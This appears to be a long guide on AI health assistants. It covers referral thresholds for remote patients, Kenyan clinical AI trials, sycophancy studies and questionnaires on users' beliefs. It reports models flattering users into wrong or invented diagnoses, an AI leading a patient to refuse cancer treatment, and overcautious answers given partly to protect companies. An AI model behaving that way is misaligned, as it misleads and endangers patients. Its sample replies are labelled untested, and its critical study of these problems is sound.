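| "The clinic is three hours away, so I'll ask here first." | Yes, unless it's an emergency | Help her |
| "This is better than guessing on my own." | Usually | Leave it alone |
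| "It will notice if my child gets worse." | No | Tell her that nobody is watching, and which signs to look for |
| "This is as good as seeing the nurse." | No | Tell her what a nurse could check that it can't, such as the child's chest or blood |

Telling her not to rely on a chatbot would challenge the first two beliefs, which are sensible, and leave the other two in place.

False beliefs about what an assistant can do may also be most common among the people with the best reasons to use one. *Lay persons' perception of the requirements for research*, a study of research in emergency care for mothers and newborns, argues that therapeutic misconception becomes more likely when a trial's care is much better than what local services offer. If assistants have a similar effect, a clear account of what the assistant can't do is more important for someone with no clinic nearby than for someone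 who will see a doctor soon.

### How many people ask because they can't get care

Two American surveys asked people why they had used AI for health information. KFF (2026) counted only "major" reasons. Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofits concerned with the cost of care, surveyed people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*).

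| Reason | All users | Users with low incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Could not afford a provider (KFF) | 19% | 32% (under $40,000 a year) |
| No regular provider or no appointment (KFF) | 18% | 25% (under $40,000 a year) |
| Could not pay for a visit (Gallup) | 14% | 32% (under $24,000 a year) |
| Could not access a provider (Gallup) | 16% | – |

In the Gallup survey, only 2% of users in households earning $180,000 or more said they could not pay for a visit. West Health reports that 27% of users said they didn't want to pay for one, about twice as many as said they couldn't. None of these figures separates distance from other access problems, so the number of people in the mother's position is unknown.

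The typical person who uses an assistant for health advice has a doctor. Yam found that 48% of upper-income Americans use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income ones. But lower-income users are much more likely to use one because they can't afford care.

In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a health care visit in the past month. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which looks too high. That total would require about 100 million recent users, but only a quarter of American adults, or roughly 67 million people, said they had ever used AI for health. The survey did not measure how many of the skipped visits were necessary.

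Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the ChatGPT Health triage study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" where people have limited access to care, despite the failures his team found.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often provide primary care in place of doctors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi that tested whether AI could help these officers.

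Only the clinical officers used the AI, and patients never saw its advice. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool, which was based on GPT-4o. It read the officers' notes during each consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. The researchers followed the patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

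Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favor (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not show that the tool reduced failures. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate.

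The researchers describe the assistance as safe. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to the hospital, and reviewers linked none of these cases to the tool. But with so few cases, the trial could not rule out rare harms. The tool improved the officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans for about four cents per patient.

In 1,000 cases where the tool showed a red signal, experts rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases, and the experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 71.6%. Like the American doctors in the NOHARM study, the officers often did not follow good suggestions.

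The officers also accepted bad recommendations. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which officers at the same clinics had used an earlier version of the tool. The tool made a potentially harmful recommendation in 7.8% of them, and officers adopted more than half of these recommendations at least in part, although follow-up found no patient who had come to harm. Some of the errors occurred because the tool did not account for local conditions. For example, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 meters above sea level.

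We can infer little from this evidence about a parent alone with a phone. The officers could examine the patient and had training that should have helped them spot mistakes, yet they still followed many of the harmful suggestions. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, and it took place in city clinics with regular audits.

### "See a doctor" when the trip costs ten times as much

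The earlier example assigned a value of 1 to the burden of a trip and 200 to the harm avoided, so the referral threshold was 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. If the burden is 10 because the mother has to borrow money, lose two days' wages and leave her other children with someone, the threshold becomes 10 ÷ 200, or 5%.

Someone with a 2% chance of serious illness should therefore go to the clinic if she lives near it. If she lives far away, her risk is the same, but on these numbers she should stay at home because the trip would cost more than it can be expected to save.

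The change also affects which policy is best for the 1,000 people in the earlier example, 10 of whom had an emergency. The last policy in the table is new.

| Policy | Trips | Emergencies missed | Total cost if a trip costs 1 | Total cost if a trip costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 0 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Send everybody | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Catch 9, send 297 others | 306 | 1 | 506 | 3,260 |
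| Catch 5, send 50 others | 55 | 5 | 1,055 | 1,550 |

When a trip costs 10, the policy that worked best for people near a clinic does worse than sending nobody. A more selective policy does best, but it misses half of the emergencies. An assistant tuned on city users could therefore give people in remote areas advice that leaves them worse off overall, and many would presumably ignore it.

Distance may also change how much harm going to the clinic prevents. If the clinic has no drugs, going prevents less harm, so the threshold rises further. This is a real concern because in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system, according to research cited in Agweyu and colleagues' trial report. But distance also lowers the threshold by making waiting more dangerous, since a child who gets worse at midnight will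 not reach a nurse until three in the morning at the earliest.

None of this changes the advice in clear emergencies. The risk for a two-year-old who won't drink and is hard to wake is surely well above 5%, so the advice is to go, however hard the trip.

### Whether to adjust the advice

An assistant could apply the higher threshold without mentioning it and tell the mother that her child can stay at home. There is a case for this, because advice that ignores what people can manage is often useless to them, and good doctors take a patient's circumstances into account all the time. The patient's circumstances or local resources called for different advice in 316 of the 1,469 consultations that the researchers reviewed, and the Kenyan tool adapted fully in 309 of those 316.

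If an assistant quietly tells a poor rural woman to put up with more risk, she would not know that a woman in the city with the same symptoms had heard something different. She might have found the money for care if she had known about the risk. The assistant could also be wrong about what she can afford, particularly if it guessed from her dialect or spelling. Some models have already given worse answers to people who seemed less educated. If assistants gave poor people this advice, the assistants' records would also make it look as though fewer poor people needed care.

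Holding everyone to one standard also has drawbacks. An assistant that keeps telling someone to see a doctor when she can't is no longer helping her. It may also frighten her or make her feel that whatever happens next is her fault.

On balance, the assistant should probably keep its judgment of the risk the same for everyone, say what it would normally recommend, and then help with the best plan the person can carry out. It knows more about the illness, and she knows more about what a trip would cost her, so she should make the trade-off herself. The assistant has to tell her plainly what the second-best plan gives up. For example, it could say this to a man with diabetes who can't pay for a doctor:

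> A doctor should see that sore on your foot this week. With diabetes, a sore that doesn't heal can turn into a bad infection. If you can't pay for a doctor, a free clinic can clean it and look for infection. They may not be able to test the blood flow in your leg, but you can ask them where to get that done. If your foot turns black or you get a fever, you need to be seen at a hospital that day.

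### A ladder of referrals

When someone can't see a doctor, other people can usually help. What those people can do varies a lot by place, so the table is only a starting point.

| Who | What they can often do | What they usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Community health worker | Look at the person, check for danger signs and, in some countries, test for malaria | Treat most serious illnesses |
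| Pharmacist | Check a dose or a combination of medicines | Examine the person fully |
| Telephone health line | Ask a nurse's questions and say which clinic is open | See or touch the person |
| Free or low-cost clinic | Examine the person, prescribe and do basic tests | Do scans or operations |
| Hospital | Treat emergencies | Keep the cost of getting there low |

An assistant should name the nearest place that can deal with the problem, even if a less useful one is closer, so that people don't have to go from one provider to the next. A man in the meningitis trial first went to a private clinic in Gaborone, the capital of Botswana, which gave him an injection for his headache. The next day he got migraine pills elsewhere. A private hospital then asked for a down payment of 40,000 pula, about $3,500, and his family paid a tenth of that for tests alone. By the time he reached the government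 hospital, where citizens are entitled to free care, he was confused and could not speak coherently.

To direct people to local care, an AI assistant needs accurate information about the health services in their area. *Enhancing research ethics and protections for uninsured and underinsured research participants* proposes that American researchers identify community health services before a trial starts, so that they can refer participants who need other care. A developer could keep a similar list for each area and check it regularly. Suggesting a phone line that nobody answers is worse than suggesting nothing, because the person loses time and perhaps her last phone credit.

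The assistant has to find out, without prying, what might keep a person from getting care. It can ask, "Is there anything that would make it hard to get there today? For some people it's money, a ride, or having no one to watch the children." This is better than "Can you afford it?", which many people would rather not answer, because it lets the person name the problem without explaining their finances. The assistant does not need to know their income or immigration status.

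The assistant should ask about symptoms before it asks about money. The parents in Burkina Faso hid facts when they thought the truth would keep them from getting treatment, and a person with no money may hide that too if she suspects that admitting it leads to worse advice. The assistant can tell her that her answer about money will not change how serious it thinks the illness is.

The assistant also should not assume it knows what the barrier is. The malaria trial gave families money for transport, but 63 of the 70 in the later survey had spent some of it on food, and only one mentioned transport. These families lived within about 5 kilometers of the health center, so for many of them the problem was probably a lack of money in general. The mother three hours from a clinic may need a vehicle.

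### A reply for the mother who can't travel today

The mother has said that her two-year-old won't drink and is hard to wake, and the assistant has told her to go to the clinic now. She answers that she can't travel today.

> Your child still needs a nurse or doctor today. I can't treat this over the phone, and waiting could be very dangerous. What is stopping you from getting there?

Suppose she has no money for a ride, and the next bus leaves at dawn.

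> Ask your neighbors and the village health worker for help right now. Tell them, "My child won't drink and is hard to wake. We need a ride tonight." Then call the clinic. Ask if they can send someone, or if you can pay later. Give your child small sips, but only if they are awake enough to swallow. If nobody can take you tonight, get on the first bus. Waiting for the bus is not as safe as going now, so keep asking for a ride until it comes.

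The assistant accepts that she has a problem but does not change its assessment of the danger. It suggests wording that should make a neighbor take her request seriously, and it mentions the bus last so that she does not settle for it too early. If the health worker comes, the visit should not delay the trip.

During the first call, the assistant told her to go if the child still had a fever two days later. If the fever has lasted that long but the child has no danger signs, the reply should be different.

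> A nurse should check your child, because the fever has gone on for four days. Your child is drinking, breathing and waking well, so going tomorrow is probably all right, but any medicine your child needs would then come a day late. Can the village health worker look at your child today? Your child would need to go right away, even at night, if they won't drink, throw up everything, are breathing fast, have a fit or are hard to wake. It would help to find out now who could drive you if that happens.

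A clinician should decide how long a delay is acceptable and which signs rule out waiting. The last sentence is there because the caregiver will have little time to find a driver if the child gets worse at midnight.

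## Reassuring people without telling them what they want to hear

A parent who asks "It's only teething, isn't it?" wants to know what is wrong with her child, but she is also frightened and has told the assistant which answer would calm her. The assistant can respond to her fear without agreeing with her guess.

### Comfort, justified reassurance and sycophancy

An assistant can comfort someone by responding to how they feel, without making any claim about what is wrong with them. Reassuring them means claiming that the danger is small, which is justified when the facts of the case support it. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Reassurance is sycophantic when it depends on what the person hopes to hear, for example if a man asks about his headaches, "It's just stress, right?" and the assistant agrees just because he hopes so.

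| | What the assistant could say | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | "Not knowing what's causing this must be hard." | It is true whatever the cause turns out to be |
| Justified reassurance | "You've had the same headaches for ten years and nothing about them has changed, so a tumor is very unlikely." | What he has said about his headaches |
| Sycophantic reassurance | "Yes, that sounds like stress." | Only his hope |

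A developer can test for sycophancy by keeping the symptoms the same and changing the answer the user suggests. If a man describes his headaches and asks "It's not a tumor, is it?", the assistant should give the same assessment as if he had asked "It's a tumor, isn't it?" An assistant that agrees both times is responding to the wording of the question.

Many people want comfort at least as much as facts. More than half of the diary entries that patients wrote for *More than Decision Support* mentioned emotional support. Many patients also found that a clear explanation of their illness eased their anxiety, so an accurate explanation can itself be comforting.

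Sometimes comfort is all an assistant can honestly offer. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tests models on a scenario about a teacher who found a lump near her collarbone three weeks ago. She already has an appointment and asks for reassurance instead of advice, though she admits that reassurance "helps for maybe twelve minutes." Nobody can tell her the lump is harmless before a doctor has examined it, but an assistant can keep her company while she waits. GPT-4.1 scored 9.0 on holding back unwanted advice, while the newer GPT-5 scored only 4.5. These scores come from one scenario judged by language models, but a more capable model is evidently not always better at comforting people.

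### How training rewards agreement

Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the model learns to give the kind of answer they pick. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, sometimes even over correct ones, so the model learns to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after this training.

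*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that collecting more comparisons can never solve the problem, because a single choice between two answers does not show whether the rater found one better or merely more agreeable. This seems too pessimistic, since raters who could check the medical facts would presumably choose fewer agreeable wrong answers, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a training change that prevents agreement from increasing.

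Training a model to sound warm can have a similar effect. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite a chatbot's replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. The warm models' error rates were higher than the originals' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and by 7.4 points on average across four tests. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's wrong belief. (The abstract gives a rise in errors of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests.)

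The gap in error rates between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, and to 12.1 points when the user expressed both an emotion and a wrong belief. A worried mother who suggests a hopeful explanation may well be doing both, although fear was not among the emotions tested.

Training on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did little harm and sometimes reduced errors, so warmth is the likely cause. Still, an assistant doesn't have to be cold. The researchers suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but it is still unclear whether this works. The models they tested date from 2024, and developers' published rules now forbid flattery. Two larger experiments from 2026 address how well models resist it under pressure.

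### Objections that contain no new facts

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly models hold to a diagnosis when a patient objects. They rewrote 1,391 cases from exam questions and case reports in the first person and asked nine models to list the five most likely diagnoses for each. Another model then played the patient for three turns, insisting on a particular diagnosis without adding any symptom or test result, so the models had no good reason to move toward a wrong belief.

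On average, the models made the patient's wrong belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the truth. In another 19.5% of conversations, they switched to a third diagnosis that the patient had not suggested. Half of the time, one model, Gemma-3-27B, adopted diseases that the researchers had invented.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models behind two popular assistants, did best at resisting the patient's belief but less well at keeping their own diagnosis.

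| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a wrong belief close to the truth | 10.7% | 15.7% |
| Changed the leading diagnosis at all in those conversations | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| Changed it when the patient only asked practical questions | 8% | 20% |
| Changed it when the patient voiced doubt but named no disease | 48% | 63% |

Luna changes its answer more often even when nobody objects. Subtracting those changes leaves about 21 points for each model, so they seem equally sensitive to a patient who argues for a wrong diagnosis. Both changed their answers more in response to vague doubt than to a named disease, perhaps because a specific wrong suggestion gives a model something to reject. On the exam cases, each lost about 12 points of accuracy after three turns of pressure toward a diagnosis close to the correct one. Most models made at least 70% of their changes at the first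 objection, so a user does not have to persist to get a different answer.

The patient argued in one of four styles. The style closest to the mother's question is that of someone who has just heard a frightening diagnosis and pushes for a milder one. In an example conversation, a 60-year-old man who has worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years has been short of breath for a year. Gemma-3-27B correctly listed silicosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by silica dust, first. The man said silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome," which does not exist. The model immediately moved Vorliera syndrome to the top of its list and became more confident in it when he asked again. A real patient who accepted that answer might keep breathing the dust.

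On average, the models adopted the beliefs of this patient and two of the other types 12.6% to 21.9% of the time. The experiment is only a rough test of false reassurance, because the researchers used the same script for every belief, and the patient sometimes called a serious disease the more manageable one. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the cases contained more clinical detail than most people would give.

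*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) studied simpler factual questions on a much larger scale, running 1.2 million trials with 500 health questions and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the user's first message included a false claim, the model went along with it 2.53% of the time. When the model first answered correctly and the user then challenged it with the false claim, the model gave in 6.99% of the time.

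These rates are much lower than those Manoranjan and colleagues found, probably because a factual question leaves less room for doubt than a diagnosis and because the user objected only once. After a challenge, they range from 0.4% to 14.1%. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate, but it also graded every answer, including its own, though its grades closely matched human raters' grades on a sample. An earlier study with questions from the same collection found more sycophancy when the false claim came first, so the effect of order may depend on the model.

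When challenged, the models were more likely to give in to users who claimed medical training. Compared with a layperson, a self-described physician had 2.62 times the odds of getting a model to give in, a medical student 2.19 times and a nurse only 1.23 times. The models had no way to check these claims. Giving more weight to a physician can still be sensible, but it is hard to see why a student should carry more weight than a nurse.

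The effect of sources depended on when they appeared.

| | False claim in the first message | False claim as a later challenge |
|---|---|---|
| User cites no source | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| User cites several invented sources | 3.08% | 5.67% |
| Model has no verified answer | 3.73% | 7.80% |
| Model has the verified answer in its instructions | 1.34% | 6.30% |

Invented sources made a false claim more persuasive at the start but less persuasive later, when the models spent more of their reasoning examining the user's evidence. Giving the model the correct answer cut sycophancy by nearly two thirds at the start but by only about a fifth after the user challenged it. A developer who connects an assistant to a reliable medical reference should still test how it responds when the user objects.

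The models gave in most often on questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, doing so 16.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other topics. This is worrying because justified reassurance often depends on knowing that a disease is rare.

### A rule for pushback

An assistant should change its assessment when it learns something that would be more common if the new assessment were right. For a new fact about the person, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

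new odds = old odds × (how common the fact is with the disease ÷ how common it is without it)

Suppose the assistant puts the chance of a disease at 5%, which is odds of 5 to 95. The person then mentions a symptom that is six times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The odds become 30 to 95, and the chance rises to 30 ÷ 125, or 24%.

The same calculation works with counts. Of 1,000 people like this, 50 have the disease and 950 don't. If the symptom occurs in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, 30 people with the disease and 95 without it have the symptom. Of those 125 people, 24% have the disease.

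| What the person says next | Times as common with the disease | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | About 1 | About 5% |
| "I still think it's that," for the third time | About 1 | About 5% |
| Mentions a symptom that points to the disease | 6 | 24% |
| Mentions a fact that points away from it | 1/3 | 1.7% |

Repeating a hope or fear about a disease adds little evidence, because people would repeat it whether or not they had the disease. If a man insists for the third time that his chest pain is only indigestion, or that it is a heart attack, his insistence doesn't change how likely a heart attack is.

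An assistant will rarely know the exact ratio, but it can usually tell whether the person has added a fact. If not, it should keep its assessment and explain it in different words, since the person may have objected because the first explanation was unclear. It should also check whether it overlooked something the person said earlier. Ping and colleagues found that when more than 40% of the sentences in two models' reasoning revisited the model's own answer, the trial ended in sycophancy about 77% of the time. This does not prove that self-doubt caused the errors, but rechecking the person's symptoms seems safer than asking whether the first answer was good enough.

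### When a patient's conviction is evidence

People with rare diseases often wait a long time for a diagnosis, and some learn to argue with doctors who have dismissed them. An assistant that ignored their convictions could add to the delay, so the rule needs to allow that they may have noticed something.

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people with certain symptoms, and those who have it are 20 times as likely to be convinced they have it as those who don't. A person's conviction then raises the chance that they have the disease to about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. That may justify a cheap blood test, but it is far too low to make the disease the leading diagnosis. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, and it would be lower for a disease that many people have just seen on television.

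A person's reasons for believing they have a disease are usually more useful to the assistant than the belief itself. If the assistant asks "What makes you think it's that?", the person may offer new facts, such as a brother with the same disease or three treatments that failed. In the experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues, one type of patient claimed to have a rare disease and to have been dismissed in the past, but offered no such facts about the case. The models still adopted this patient's belief 43.0% of the time, more often than for any other type of patient. The rate ranged from 9.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 71.1% for a small Llama model.

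The same paper recounts the death of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic leukemia. In 2025 an AI convinced him, wrongly, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment, even after his son consulted two doctors whose study the AI had cited and misdescribed. By the time he changed his mind, it was too late. The AI reinforced a frightening belief, so sycophancy can also keep people from treatment without comforting them.

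Making a model firmer can also make it ignore good corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy is a fault in a model's useful ability to revise its answers when it gets new information. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer from either the user or a source described as trustworthy. On half the questions, the model's first answer had been wrong and the suggestion was right.

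| | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 yielded to users far less often than Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet 5 was the firmest model in the diagnosis experiment. But Opus 5 also rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including many that would have corrected its mistakes. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between the user and the credible source, with a gap of 20 points compared with 6 for Opus 5. A developer therefore needs to test both whether a model resists unsupported claims and whether it accepts good corrections.

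Instructions to be less sycophantic reduced both kinds of change. Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed a user's wrong claim about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. So the models seem to give a user's claim too much weight even when the user's approval isn't at stake, though training on approval may have taught them to do this.

A health assistant bluntly instructed not to give in to users could discount a mother who says her child has stopped drinking. It should generally believe what people report seeing or feeling, and judge their conclusions separately. The mother is the best available witness to how much her child drinks, but she is guessing at the cause.

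### What people prefer

Users are unlikely to push developers toward firmer assistants, because they tend to prefer agreeable ones. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments, 1,604 participants read or received replies that either did or did not take their side in a personal conflict. Those with the sycophantic replies rated them about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person.

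These experiments were about quarrels, and people may want more candor when they ask about a lump. But a company that judges its assistant by ratings and return visits would have a reason to make it more agreeable on both subjects.

Warning people does not seem to solve the problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 2,610 people talk to an AI about a real conflict. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust but did not reliably make them less certain that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect.

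Therapists reassure people much less than chatbots do, though their clients presumably like agreement too. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) examined how 17 therapists and several chatbots from May 2024 replied to the same two scripted clients.

| Average over the study | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Reassured the client | 0.2 times | 1.6 times |
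| Affirmed something the client said or did | 0.8 times | 2.3 times |
| Asked the client to say more | 6.6 times | 3.4 times |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 times | 7.4 times |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

The chatbots reassured eight times as often as the therapists, but they also wrote far more. Per word, they reassured about twice as often and asked the client to say more only about a seventh as often. The shortage of questions may be the bigger problem, since an assistant that has not asked about someone's symptoms has little basis for reassuring them. The study was small, the chatbots are old, and therapists may hold back reassurance for reasons that do not apply to a question about a rash.

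### Needless alarm and repeated reassurance

An assistant that never reassured anyone would avoid false reassurance, but it would still do harm. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that overly cautious answers can worsen health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that companies give such answers partly to protect themselves. They cite a study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking their symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. In another, more than half of symptom-checker app users scored above the clinical cutoff for health anxiety. If users of AI assistants are similar, anxious people are too large a group to treat as an exception.

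An answer can cause needless alarm even if every statement in it is true. Guo and colleagues describe research on two AI search tools that answered questions about the complications of medical procedures. At most 5% of the answers included the fact that the complications were rare. Anyone who reads a list of complications without their frequencies is likely to overestimate the danger.

Reassurance can also feed anxiety when someone keeps asking for it. The relief doesn't last, as the teacher with the lump knew, and the person can learn to ask again whenever the worry returns. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), an account of one person's three years of using ChatGPT for panic attacks, recommends that developers build in "closure," a stopping point for repeated checking. One person's experience is weak evidence, but the rule for pushback leads to the same advice. A fifth question about the same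 symptom adds no information to the fourth, so it doesn't require a new assessment.

The man with the ten-year headaches might ask for the fourth time in an evening whether he has a tumor. The assistant could reply:

> I can hear that this is still scaring you. You've told me nothing new since you first asked, so my answer is still that a tumor is very unlikely. I don't think hearing it again will help for long, so let's stop checking for tonight. If you get a sudden headache that's the worst of your life, or you can't speak properly, call an ambulance. You don't need to watch for those, because you'd notice. If this worry keeps coming back, a doctor can help with that too.

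Safety-net advice is a problem for anxious people because they may check every hour for the signs it lists. The assistant should therefore name only signs the person could hardly miss. It must still take any new symptom seriously, since people with health anxiety get sick like everyone else. It also needs some record of earlier conversations to recognize a repeated question. Without one, someone who opens a new chat each time may get the full reassurance again.

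### "It's only teething, isn't it?"

In the invented case, the mother asks on the phone whether teething explains her two-year-old's fever, which has lasted two days. Her guess is reasonable, since back teeth come in at around this age, but doctors generally hold that teething does not cause a real fever and raises a child's temperature only slightly, if at all. The assistant has not yet asked about danger signs, so it cannot honestly say that the child is all right.

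> Two days of fever is hard on both of you, and I can see why you'd hope it's teething. Teething can make a child sore and cranky, but it doesn't usually cause a fever like this. It could still be something mild, but I need to ask a few questions before I can say if it's safe to wait. Can you wake your child as easily as usual?

The first sentence comforts her, and the next corrects her without suggesting that she was foolish to ask. "It could still be something mild" keeps the correction from sounding like bad news.

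Suppose her answers to all the questions are reassuring and there is no malaria in the area. She then says that her sister is sure it's the teeth. The assistant should ask what her sister has seen, and if the answer is only a swollen gum, it could say:

> Your sister may be right that a tooth is coming in, but I still don't think it's causing the fever. Your child is drinking, breathing and waking well, so I think you can stay home tonight. If any of that changes, your child should be seen at the clinic, even if teething seems to be the cause.

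Agreeing with the sister could do harm, even though the advice for tonight would be the same. A mother who believes that teething explains the fever may use it to explain whatever happens next. If the child refuses a cup at midnight, she could put it down to sore gums and wait until morning.

She might call back and say, "He won't drink anything now, but it's just his gums." His refusal to drink is a new fact and a danger sign, even though she sounds as if she is only repeating the same belief for the third time.

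> I'm glad you called back. That changes what I think you should do. A child with a fever who won't drink needs to see a nurse or doctor now. His gums may be sore, but we can't count on that being the reason. Who can take you to the clinic?

Like the earlier replies, these are untested. Some parents may hear "I still don't think it's causing the fever" as an insult to the sister, and a mother who feels insulted may not call back at midnight.

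## Testing whether people have understood the limits

A developer can search an assistant's replies for a caveat in seconds, but finding out whether anyone believed it or acted differently because of it takes much longer. A simple quiz might not reveal that, since the woman who could define "random" would probably have passed one.

### The Therapeutic Misconception Scale

Early studies of therapeutic misconception relied on long interviews, which are slow and hard to compare. In *Therapeutic misconception in research subjects*, Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues (2012) tried to develop a short questionnaire to replace them. They recruited 220 participants from clinical trials at four American academic medical centers. Each person rated 28 statements and was interviewed about the trial. The researchers then used factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to go together, to drop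 the statements that fitted poorly.

Ten statements remained, each scored from 1 to 5, which gives the total of 10 to 50 used in the reframing trial. They cover three beliefs. The table paraphrases an example of each from Psychiatric News and gives the share of participants whose interviews showed that belief.

| Belief | Example statement | Showed it in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment is individualized | The study gives each person the treatment and dose that suit them best | 24.5% |
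| Benefit comes first | A researcher's main task is to make sure the research helps participants | 35% |
| The purpose is care | The study exists to give everyone in it the best treatment available | 15% |

In the interviews, 50.5% of people showed at least one misconception. The questionnaire agreed with the interviews only moderately, with an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. At the best cutoff, it flagged 72% of the people who had a misconception and 39% of those who did not, so about a third of the people it flagged did not have one. Appelbaum and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire cannot determine whether a particular person has a misconception.

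A questionnaire that flags 72% of people who hold a mistaken belief, but also 39% of those who don't, is more useful for comparing groups, where individual errors partly average out. It would be worst at identifying people who hold a rare belief. If only 100 of 1,000 users thought that a nurse was reading their messages, it would flag 72 of them along with 351 others.

Agreeing is the wrong response to all three example statements, so someone who tends to agree with whatever a form states would seem to have a misconception. If that habit is more common among people with less schooling, it may explain part of the link between education and misconception.

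### A proposed questionnaire for assistants

No one seems to have built an equivalent for health assistants. Henderson and colleagues argued that researchers need an agreed definition before they can measure a misconception, so a developer should start by listing the false beliefs that could hurt someone. The statements below are an untested proposal, written for parents.

| What it tests | Statement | Correct answer for most assistants |
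|---|---|---|
| Examination | "The assistant has checked how sick my child looks." | No |
| History | "It knows what medicines my child takes, even if I never said." | No |
| Follow-up | "Someone will call me if my child gets worse." | No |
| Oversight | "A nurse reads my messages." | No |
| Missing facts | "If I leave something out, the advice could be wrong." | Yes |
| Reliability | "When it sounds sure, it is always right." | No |
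| Own case | "It makes mistakes, but not about something as simple as a fever." | No |

The last two statements test for misestimation, so they need a separate score. The one about fevers is meant to identify people who, like the woman in the trial, accept a limit in general but think it doesn't apply to them. The correct answers also depend on the product, since an assistant connected to medical records may well know what medicines a child takes.

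Someone should read the statements aloud to people who want that, as Christopher and colleagues did for nine of their participants. "Yes," "no" and "not sure" are easier to use over the phone than a five-point scale. An open question, such as "What does the assistant know about your child right now?", should come before the statements, because people can tell from the statements what the right answers are about.

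To validate the questionnaire, a developer could start with about 30 statements, interview 200 users and keep the statements whose answers best match the interviews. The developer should then check whether people who score badly also follow more wrong advice. If they don't, the questionnaire may only measure whether people can recite the limits.

### What trust scales miss

Researchers have many questionnaires about trust in AI, but *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* notes that none is universally accepted. Its own questionnaire includes the statement "Smart (AI) technology cares about our well-being" and counts agreement as trust. Among users of a health assistant, agreement might indicate a misconception.

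*Empowering breast cancer clients through AI chatbots* uses 24 statements, including "I trust AI to provide accurate and up-to-date information about breast cancer." The score can't reveal overtrust unless someone also measures the chatbot's accuracy. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* measures "calibrated illness appraisal," which sounds closer to what a developer needs, but it relies on people's own ratings of how well they interpret their symptoms. Such self-ratings can be unreliable, as the trial participants in Argentina showed.

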